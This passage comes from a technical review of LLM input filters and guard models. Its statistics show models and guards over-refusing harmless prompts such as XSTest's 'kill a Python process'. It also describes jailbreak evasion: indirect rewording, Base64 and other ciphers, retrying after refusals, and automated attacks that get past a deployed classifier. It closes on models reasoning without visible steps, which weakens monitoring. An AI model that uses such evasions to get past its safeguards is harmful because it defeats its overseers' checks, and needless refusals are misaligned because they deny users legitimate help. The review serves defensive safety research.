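These attackers could try again after each refusal, and they learned from a refusal that they needed to change something. Zhao and colleagues looked at 100 PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter. Only 12 succeeded on the first attempt, but 80 had succeeded by the fourth. The sample contains no failed attacks, so it cannot show how often the filter works, but it shows how much an attacker gains from retrying.

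Replacing the smallest analyser tested, GPT-4.1 nano, with GPT-5 lowered the full system's attack success rate only from 21% to 19%. The fake answers may have hidden some of the stronger model's benefit. When the analyser catches early attempts, the fake answers can end the attack before the attacker makes an attempt the analyser would have missed.

### Guard models that read the policy

A trained classifier has to be retrained when its policy changes. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an operator can instead change a rule by editing the written policy. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating without first collecting thousands of examples. OpenAI trained the internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts.

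Several other developers have built guards that accept a policy this way. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard with built-in categories, such as malicious code and dangerous weapons, that an operator can adjust with written rules. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists a similar 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that was trained on a larger model's written reasoning.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) makes estimating intent an explicit step. Its guard first works out what the user is really asking for, paying particular attention to role-play, hypothetical scenarios and indirect phrasing. It then picks out the relevant rules and checks the request against them. Finally, it returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules. Intent comes first so that the wording of the rules can't influence how the guard interprets the request. The 4-billion-parameter version gave the right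 verdict 84.5% of the time on average across benchmarks that supply their own policies.

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared guards on five public safety benchmarks and a test set of their own, which used policies absent from their guard's training. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a guard's flags that are correct with the share of violations it catches.

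| Guard | Average F1 | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.7 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard (8B), no reasoning | 83.3 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard (8B), with reasoning | 83.9 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 90.5 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 82.0 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every rule | 89.7 | 11.6 |
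| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard rules only | 90.3 | 7.5 |

The guards that accept a policy scored higher than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, whose safety categories are fixed. But written reasoning accounts for little of that difference. It added 0.6 points for DynaGuard and 0.4 for AdaGuard, while the highest reasoning setting made gpt-oss-safeguard much worse and much slower. Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose Google model, scored 90.3 in 3.9 seconds when the researchers told it to give only verdicts.

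### Does naming the purpose lead to the right verdict?

Methods that ask a model to state a request's purpose assume that if it can do so, it will also classify the request correctly. Some evidence supports this. On a smaller version of Vicuna, a plain safety reminder lowered the attack success rate from 79.0% to 48.0%, and Intention Analysis lowered it to 2.9%. Stating the intention, or at least answering in two steps, helped far more than the reminder. But Zhang and colleagues found that the method could tolerate some errors in the stated intentions, which suggests that the model's answer did not always depend on the intention it stated.

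Yeo and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They took attack prompts that had fully succeeded against ordinary models, added the intentions that their trained models had written, and tried the prompts again. GPT-4.1 mini then refused almost every time and Llama refused much more often, but even an accurate description of the purpose had limited effect on Qwen, which had weak safety training.

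In another test, researchers trained Llama to state intentions using only the harmless examples. The model learned to do this but still gave harmful answers to many attacks. The researchers also retrained models on harmful answers and then applied Intention Analysis. In one example, the model recognised that the request was harmful but answered it anyway.

A separate filter avoids that last problem, because the operator's software can enforce the verdict whatever the target model would have done. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to separate naming an intent from judging it. The target model first reduces a request to a list of short "core intents". The defence then sends each one back to the model as a separate request, preceded by a safety instruction. If the model refuses any of them, the defence rejects the original request. Extracting the intents turns a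 disguised request into a plain one, which models are usually more likely to refuse.

A filter that infers a request's purpose correctly must still apply the right rule. Li and colleagues took requests that broke a rule in a supplied policy and deleted only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to follow supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36%, probably because it often applied a built-in standard of harm instead of the policy. Reordering the rules was enough to lower DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

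Reasoning made Qwen3-4B better at following a policy, but it can also lead a guard to abandon a correct verdict. To discourage this, Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained AdaGuard with a larger penalty when reasoning overturns a correct quick verdict than when the quick and reasoned verdicts are both wrong.

### Delay and extra model calls

A guard that writes out its reasoning takes longer because it has to run once for every token it writes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares such a guard with one that reads its verdict directly from a single run. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote about 200 tokens per request at its lowest reasoning setting and 1,600 at its highest. Intention Analysis adds a smaller delay, raising the average time per request on Vicuna-13B from 15.1 to 22.1 seconds.

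The number of model calls Chen and colleagues' defence makes depends on the request. A harmless request with five core intents needs at least seven: one to find the intents, five to test them and one to answer. Zhao and colleagues report that their system adds only about 374 input tokens and 3.4 output tokens to a harmless request. So few output tokens leave no room for a written reason, so the configuration they measured probably returned little more than a verdict.

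A guard can reduce the delay by reasoning only about difficult cases. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a quick verdict, stops if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise reasons about the policy and reviews its answer. AdaGuard decides for each rule whether to reason about it, which cut its average time by about a third compared with reasoning about every rule, with no loss of accuracy. However, a well-disguised request may look easy, and if the guard is confidently wrong about it, it will skip the reasoning that might have exposed the disguise.

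Li and colleagues' guard analyzes intent and policy in ten internal steps made of numbers instead of words, and writes out only its verdict. It ran about 11 times as fast as a model of the same size that reasoned in text. The operator can still see which rule the guard flagged a request for breaking, but can no longer read how it interpreted the request.

OpenAI uses more computing power where it considers the risk serious. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user is already getting an answer, and steps in if the result is "unsafe". In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power.

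### Guards that the text misleads

A story that persuades the target model may also persuade a filter that understands language, especially if the two are the same model. Yeo and colleagues saw this with Intention Analysis, where some models missed the hidden harm and then answered in the tone the attack had asked for, despite the safety reminders.

Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by judging the short core intents without the story around them. They also split long prompts and extract the intents from each part separately, so that a harmful sentence is less likely to be missed. But the model that extracts the intents still has to read the original text, and if it leaves out a harmful intent, the later checks can't detect it.

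### Refusing harmless requests

Checking for bad intentions can make a model find them in harmless requests. Yeo and colleagues give the example "How can I smash my exam next week". With some defences, models refused to answer, and with others they interpreted it as a question about cheating. In a test of 250 harmless questions of this kind, Intention Analysis increased refusals, while Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse less often than they did with no defence. This is probably because Intent-FT was trained on harmless requests and contains no repeated safety warnings.

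Zhang and colleagues say that Intention Analysis does not compromise helpfulness, but their figures are mixed. They gave models everyday instructions and measured how often a judge preferred their answers over a reference model's. With Intention Analysis, this rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 86.4% to 78.6% for DeepSeek 67B, though it rose slightly for Vicuna-13B.

Zhao and colleagues found almost no loss on a test of how well models follow instructions about length and format. Such a test probably contains few suspicious-looking requests, so the result is weak evidence about mistaken refusals.

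Chen and colleagues' rule is to reject a request if any one of its intents draws a refusal, which makes long requests more likely to be wrongly rejected. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless intents and its mistakes are independent. A harmless request with one intent then has a 2% chance of rejection, but one with ten has about an 18% chance. A developer who pastes in a long log file with several questions would be refused far more often than someone who asks a single question.

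## Do intent-based filters respond to meaning or to wording?

A filter that judges intent should give the same verdict when someone rewords a request without changing what it asks for. Most guard models fail this test. They flag far fewer harmful requests when the wording is mild, and some also flag harmless requests that contain alarming words.

The table compares an ideal intent classifier with a program that only looks for alarming words.

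| Request | Word detector | Intent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim, alarming words | Flags it | Flags it |
| Harmful aim, mild words | Passes it | Flags it |
| Harmless aim, alarming words | Flags it | Passes it |
| Harmless aim, mild words | Passes it | Passes it |

A test can distinguish filters that respond to meaning from filters that respond to wording only if it includes harmless requests that sound alarming or harmful requests that sound innocent. If it contains only openly harmful requests and everyday questions, a list of alarming words could score as well as a perfect judge of intent.

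### Harmful requests in milder words

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared indirect, direct and blunt wordings of 647 harmful requests from public collections. A harmless equivalent is asking how a process might come to an end, how to stop it, or how to kill it. Two language models checked that the aim stayed the same across wordings, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

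Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts from real conversations. The last row of the table shows how often the target model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, answered a request at least once in eight tries.

| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
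| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Answered by the target model | 53% | 11% | 2% |

As the wording became milder, every guard flagged less and the target model answered more. The guards were therefore weakest where the model was least likely to refuse on its own, which is where a filter matters most. Gemma refused 344 of the requests in their blunt form but answered them in a milder one. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of these milder versions, and the best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. When Karne let the guards flag 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, they still missed more than a third.

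Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar drop with rewordings they wrote by hand. They tested 15 guards on 100 very unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B missed one prompt in the original wording and 32 in the indirect wording. Four Granite Guardian models from IBM missed 3 to 9 of the indirect prompts, while the other eleven guards missed 21 to 51.

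The study did not include harmless prompts in indirect wording, so the Granite Guardian models may have interpreted the prompts better or may just have flagged prompts more readily. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because they flagged between 7% and 62% of harmless prompts with typos, compared with at most 3% for the other guards.

### Is a milder request the same request?

Karne tested the objection that a filter is right to pass indirect requests because they are less harmful. Two models graded Gemma's answers against the original request, and for 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both rated at least one answer harmful.

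However, an input filter has only the request to go on, and indirect wording gives less evidence of a harmful aim. Even a perfect judge of intent would be less sure about an indirect request than about a blunt one, so some of the drop in flags may be reasonable.

A second experiment suggests that bluntness itself also affects the verdict. Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing a text) between indirect and blunt requests. Karne then added this difference to the guard's activity while it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The text did not change, but the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while adding a random change of the same size had no effect.

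Adding a signal for bluntness, taken from harmless text, was enough to make the guard flag almost everything. This was only one guard, and adding numbers to its internal activity may create states that no real text would produce.

### Verdicts that change with a paraphrase

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models on ordinary paraphrases of models' responses, not users' requests, so its results only indirectly concern input filters. A small language model rewrote each response several times and discarded rewrites it judged to have changed the meaning. The guards scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the cutoff between the two labels.

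| Guard's verdict on the original | Share of responses with at least one paraphrase that flipped the label |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or below) | 36% to 75% |
| Ambiguous | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently safe (0.75 or above) | 0.06% to 0.8% |

In one example, a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The word "unsafe" may have caused the difference.

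The figures for confidently unsafe responses probably overstate the problem. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell into this group, and a response counted as unstable if just one paraphrase flipped its classification. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. One turned "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country", and Llama Guard 3's score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is a common taunt aimed at immigrants, so a lower score is reasonable.

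### Benchmarks full of alarming words

Researchers often test safety on AdvBench and HarmBench, which also supplied harmful requests for the perplexity studies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that both benchmarks overuse openly incriminating phrases, such as "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". They argue that real attackers rarely write like this because these phrases are easy to detect.

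Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are also nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had a near-duplicate. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model that refuses one version of a request can therefore score many times for what is essentially the same refusal.

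The researchers removed near-duplicate requests from AdvBench and tested ten models on the rest, with and without the alarming phrases. The table shows the average attack success rate, including on StrongREJECT, a third collection that they had not used to develop their method.

| Collection | Original wording | Without alarming phrases |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
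| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

This experiment tested the models' own refusals, not separate filters. Some of the new versions also moved the request into a fictional setting, which may change its meaning, since a question about a game world is often just about the game. An answer counted as a success only if it served the original aim and could be used in the real world with reasonable adjustments. That reduces the problem, but GPT-5.1 both wrote the new versions and judged the answers. The results also do not show how much of the increase came from removing the phrases and how much from changing the setting.

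A low attack success rate on the original requests is weak evidence of how a model handles the same aims when they are worded differently. The same problem applies to filters, because one could score well on AdvBench by recognising a few dozen phrases.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest to measure the opposite error, rejecting harmless requests. It includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). According to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a strong result on XSTest indicates that a guard relies less on keywords.

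*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that intent-based filters respond to meaning. On XSTest, 98% of WildGuard's flags were correct, but on OR-Bench, a newer test with harmless prompts that look harmful, only 40% were. Some of the gap is due to the different proportions of harmful prompts in the two tests.

WildGuard may pass XSTest prompts partly because they are phrased as questions. In its training data, words such as "What" and "How" are typical of harmless prompts. These words make up about 29% of XSTest's harmless prompts, close to the 33% in the training data, but only 15% of OR-Bench's.

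The latest models rarely refuse XSTest prompts, but they still refuse many harmless prompts from newer collections. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six production models on public collections in August 2026. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, has an input classifier that blocks some prompts before the model can refuse them. The table shows results for three collections of harmless prompts.

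| Collection | Refused by the model itself, range across six models | Refused by Opus 5 itself | Blocked by Opus 5's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% to 2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% to 32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 15.2% to 45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier caused 74% of Opus 5's refusals. Some of these blocks may come from Anthropic's deliberate safety margin, and the figures do not show whether particular words caused them.

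Another of Jordan's results suggests that current models react to more than the topic of a request. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time.

Guard models seem to respond to both meaning and wording, which makes them more like form filters than their developers' descriptions suggest. They still do better than a simple word list, which would flag nearly every harmless XSTest prompt and miss most indirect requests. Karne found that guards without extra training flagged at most 4% of the harmless prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 59% of indirect requests. A benchmark can show whether a guard responds to meaning or wording only if it includes harmful requests in mild words and harmless requests in alarming ones.

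### How training teaches shortcuts

In WildGuard's training data, harmful prompts tend to be commands ("Write a blog post...") and harmless ones tend to be questions, so a guard can learn to judge prompts by their phrasing. To test this, Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless lists of words typical of harmful prompts. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged these lists more often than lists of random words, and flagged longer ones more often than shorter ones. Since the lists expressed no intent, the guards must have been responding to the words themselves.

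Harmless wording can cause a model to refuse a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines what is left of harmful training examples after the openly harmful words are removed. A request for a malware tutorial, for instance, might leave "Write a step-by-step tutorial". A model can learn to associate that phrase with refusal and then refuse a harmless request that contains it. In the models' internal activity, harmless requests they refused were closer to these leftover phrases than harmless requests they accepted.

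Further training of the same kind may not correct the problem. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model during reinforcement learning that rewarded safe responses. For the first 40 steps, the model seemed to base refusals mainly on the formatting around a user's message. From step 40 to step 100, its reward was already close to the maximum, but its refusals of harmless prompts kept rising, which suggests that it had started to rely on alarming words. After step 100, it had little left to learn from because it was earning nearly the full reward.

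Guards that judge responses can pick up a similar shortcut. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that responses with refusal phrases are almost always labeled safe in two common training sets, and that guards learn to treat those phrases as a sign of safety.

Requiring a guard to state the user's intent does not necessarily stop it from responding to wording. Ferrao and colleagues trained guards on examples that paired prompts with their intentions. On harmless prompts, the guards often described the purpose correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of alarming words. On disguised harmful prompts, the guards tended to repeat the cover story as the user's intent.

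Giving alarming words less weight is a poor solution on its own, because they are often real evidence of harm. Tasawong and colleagues ran WildGuard on shuffled prompts to estimate how much of its verdict came from individual words, then subtracted that amount. Fully correcting for words typical of harmful prompts raised the share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%.

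### Training a guard to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give every paraphrase of a response the same score, without needing any human labels. For each set of n paraphrases, they chose a target score t and trained the guard to reduce its average distance from that target:

Loss = ( |p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t| ) / n

Each p is the guard's score for one paraphrase, where a higher score means safer. The training target determines which label the whole set moves towards. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a harmful response the scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to call all five safe, including the three it had correctly flagged.

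In the experiments, using the mean as the target raised scores and made the guards more lenient. Labels flipped less often, but partly because the guards labeled nearly everything safe, and accuracy on a separate safety test fell by about 1%. The paper's own method chooses a low target when a few unusually high scores pull the mean up. In the example, it would use the 25th percentile, which is 0.2. This method cut flip rates by about 58% on average and raised accuracy by about 2.5%.

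Consistency does not guarantee correct verdicts. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma model's average flip rate fell from 35% to 6.5%, but its accuracy was still only 49% on a test with two possible labels. For styles not used in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, flips from confidently unsafe to safe became rarer for all six guards, but flips from confidently safe to unsafe became more common for three.

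Karne instead trained Qwen3Guard on different combinations of labelled harmful and harmless requests. The table shows results on requests outside the training data, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The first column of results covers indirect harmful requests that the target model would answer.

| Added training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
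|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus harmless OR-Bench prompts | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When a style of writing appeared under only one label in the training data, the guard treated the style as a sign of that label. It learned to flag indirect wording when all the indirect examples were harmful. The OR-Bench prompts had the opposite effect because they are indirect, close to harmful topics and all labelled safe. Including both harmful and safe examples of each style removed most of this problem. It also raised the average share of prompts caught from 44% to 55% across 24 test sets of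 harmful prompts that the guard had never seen.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data that keeps the wording similar while changing the aim. For each harmful category, it pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, using the same alarming vocabulary where possible. A filter can't separate these pairs by looking for words like "malware", but prompts written by a set procedure may differ in other ways that it could learn.

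The last version of Karne's guard was also trained on harmless requests that contain alarming words, and was penalized for changing the original guard's scores on harmless text. This halved the false alarm rate on XSTest to 4.8%, which was still 12 times the original guard's rate. An operator that wants to catch more mildly worded harmful requests may therefore have to block more harmless ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

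## What happens when the model can read text that the filter cannot?

The guards in the rewording tests could read the requests they misjudged, but a filter may not be able to read a request in a cipher at all, even when the target model reads it easily. This difference between what the target and the filter can decode or understand is called the capability gap. An intent filter that can't read the request has nothing to judge, and a form filter can flag the text but can't tell whether it is harmful. The gap can widen even if the filter doesn't change, because a new target model may read ciphers that the old one could not.

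### Safety training covers fewer kinds of text

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced the problem to a difference between pretraining and safety training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection, and it picks up skills such as reading Base64. Safety training comes later and uses a smaller, narrower set of examples, probably with little or no Base64. A model can therefore learn to follow encoded instructions without learning to refuse the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation.

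They tested the idea on 32 harmful requests. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, each answered only 3% of them. The table shows the results when both the request and the answer had to be in Base64. "Unclear" covers replies that were off topic or showed that the model had not understood the request.

| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
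|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful answers mainly because it could not read the requests. GPT-4 could read them and still refused two thirds, so its safety training partly carried over to Base64. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three of the 32 requests (9%).

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter model that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. This argument applies only to filters that judge meaning. Researchers have used a similar gap between filter and model to prove that a filter with less computing power than the model it protects must miss some requests.

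Wei and colleagues also expected the problem to grow as models improved. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they thought a successor might. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of mismatched generalisation to attacks that combine several techniques, each of which a model can resist when it is used alone.

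### A gap that varies by cipher

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, measured how well five models from 2024 could decode different ciphers. They encoded 78 harmless texts in each cipher, showed the models one worked example, and asked them to recover the originals. The table gives the share of texts each model decoded exactly. The Atbash cipher reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z and B becomes Y.

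| Model | Caesar | Atbash | Morse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 17% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 28% | 56% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | 0% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 1% | 0% |

These models are old, and current ones probably read more ciphers. But the figures show that the gap depends on both the pair of models and the cipher. If an operator had used GPT-4o mini to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap in exact decoding would have been 41 percentage points for the Caesar cipher and 62 for Atbash. Replacing the filter with the larger GPT-4o would have cut the Caesar gap to 9 points but widened the Atbash gap to 73.

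A filter doesn't need to decode a request exactly to judge it. An exact-match test counts one wrong letter as a failure, but the text would usually still show what the request was about. On a similarity scale where 1 means a perfect copy, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.93 for the Caesar cipher, so it recovered most of the text even when it made mistakes. It averaged 0.68 for Atbash, and text decoded that poorly might often be too garbled to judge.

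All five models failed on AES, a modern encryption standard. If neither the filter nor the target model can read a text, blocking it prevents no harm unless the target has a tool that can decode it.

### The jailbreak tax

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. A model that has to decode a question and follow a jailbreak's other instructions may do worse at the task itself. This loss of quality is the jailbreak tax. Researchers often express it as a share of the model's normal score:

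Jailbreak tax = (normal score − score under the jailbreak) / normal score

For example, if a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a jailbreak lowers that to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues found taxes ranging from near zero to over 90%, depending on the attack.

A high tax would give some protection even when a filter failed, because the attacker would get a poor answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this protection lasts as models improve. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, including people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which takes reports of weaknesses from outsiders.

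They applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions with known correct answers, taken from five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning. For every jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to reason step by step or to decode the text first, and kept the best score. This imitated an attacker who adjusts a jailbreak until it works well.

The researchers tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and tested Opus 4.6 again with its thinking set to the maximum. Under the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Even with the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5's normal score on all five tests.

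The ability to decode ciphers seems to explain much of this trend. The researchers checked what three of the models had written while answering GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the questions (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A model that can't read a question can only guess the answer, but stronger models are also better at science, so the correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from decoding.

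The tax also depended on the type of jailbreak. For jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play, it fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. For complex ciphers, it fell more gradually from one model to the next.

Decoding accounts for only part of the tax. Across all the models, the tax averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needed the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly needed recall. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it. In a preliminary test of longer, multi-step work, the tax from some of the jailbreaks averaged 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. An attacker who wants help with a long project may therefore still get substantially worse help.

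Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the tax in a safety case, a developer's evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to release. They tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. If the tax is higher on harmful requests, the protection is greater than these figures suggest, but a developer would need to test that for each model before counting on it.

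### Ciphers against a deployed classifier

Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. The researchers applied each one to 25 harmful biology prompts, sampled replies from three Claude models, and ran the results through the classifier. A few complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. An automated attack evaded the classifier almost every time while reducing the models' ability very little.

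This was an exchange classifier, which judges the model's response together with the input, so the results don't show how well an input filter would have done. The classifier may have recognised some ciphers by their form. In other cases the response, which an input filter doesn't see, may have been readable when the request was not.

Even so, the result is evidence against a strict version of safety-capability parity. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the models they protect, yet this one stopped most of the ciphers. A safeguard may not need to match the model's general ability if it can recognise the disguises the model can read.

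The figures for complex ciphers may overstate the danger in one respect. A jailbreak counted as evading the classifier whenever the classifier did not block the exchange, which would include any cases where the model misread the cipher and wrote something harmless. A model that reads those ciphers better would make fewer such mistakes and would probably lose less than a third of its ability.

### When confusion looks like safety

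Tests of weaker models can give a false impression of safety for the same reason. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, took 300 harmful requests, wrote each in seven forms, and gave the resulting 2,100 prompts to five small open models. Another language model sorted most of the replies into four outcomes: harmful, safe, not understood, and impossible to classify. The table shows four of the seven forms.

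| Form of the request | Harmful | Safe | Not understood | Impossible to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Leetspeak with emojis | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% |
| Base64 with emojis | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% |

The share of safe responses fell by more than half when requests were written in Base64 instead of plain English. Of the 343 requests that drew a harmful answer in plain English, 299 drew a confused one in Base64 and only 34 drew a safe one. A test that counted every non-harmful reply as a refusal would show the refusal rate rising from about 77% to almost 100%, which would look like a large improvement in safety.

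Some of the confused replies had little to do with the request. Mistral 7B's replies, for example, often claimed to have decoded the text and then answered a different question. In reply to a request about attacking a database, it gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A harmless reply of this kind doesn't show whether the model would have refused if it had decoded the request correctly.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Mistral 7B answered 91% of the plain-English requests, so it accounts for about 273 of the 343 harmful answers. It failed to understand nearly 97% of the Base64 requests. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, handled 83% of the Base64 requests safely, although some of these responses may have been short refusals of text it had not fully understood.

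The study includes no harmless prompts in the same forms, so it can't separate a general difficulty with Base64 from a reaction to harmful content. If a model reads harmless Base64 well but seems confused by harmful Base64, the confusion may be a kind of refusal. The automated judge also labeled encoded prompts "not understood" more often than a human checker did, so the true "not understood" rate may be lower than 65.6%.

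Maskey and colleagues tested both harmless texts and harmful instructions, and their results suggest that a text's harmfulness affects whether a model decodes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of the harmless texts in the Caesar cipher but only 64% of the harmful instructions. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90% and 76%. Claude could clearly read the cipher, so many of its failures on the harmful instructions were probably refusals.

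The models Maddula tested had 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, about the size of many guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. A guard model of this size may have the same trouble reading Base64 unless its developers trained it on encoded examples. A target model that can't read a harmful request can't help with it, but a filter that can't read the request may let it through.

### Decoding without visible steps

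Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model decodes a request in that reasoning, another system can check the plain text. A model that decodes a request internally leaves no such text, so an operator would have to look for evidence in the answer or in the model's internal activity.

There is some evidence that models are getting better at solving problems without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reports that several of the properties that make these systems possible to monitor are weakening. One test measured how hard a problem models could solve without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong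 competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes at most.

This test used maths problems, so it doesn't show how well a model can decode a cipher without writing anything down. The wider study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is also about a different safeguard. It describes monitors that review an AI agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while it works, whereas an input filter runs before the target model has done any reasoning.

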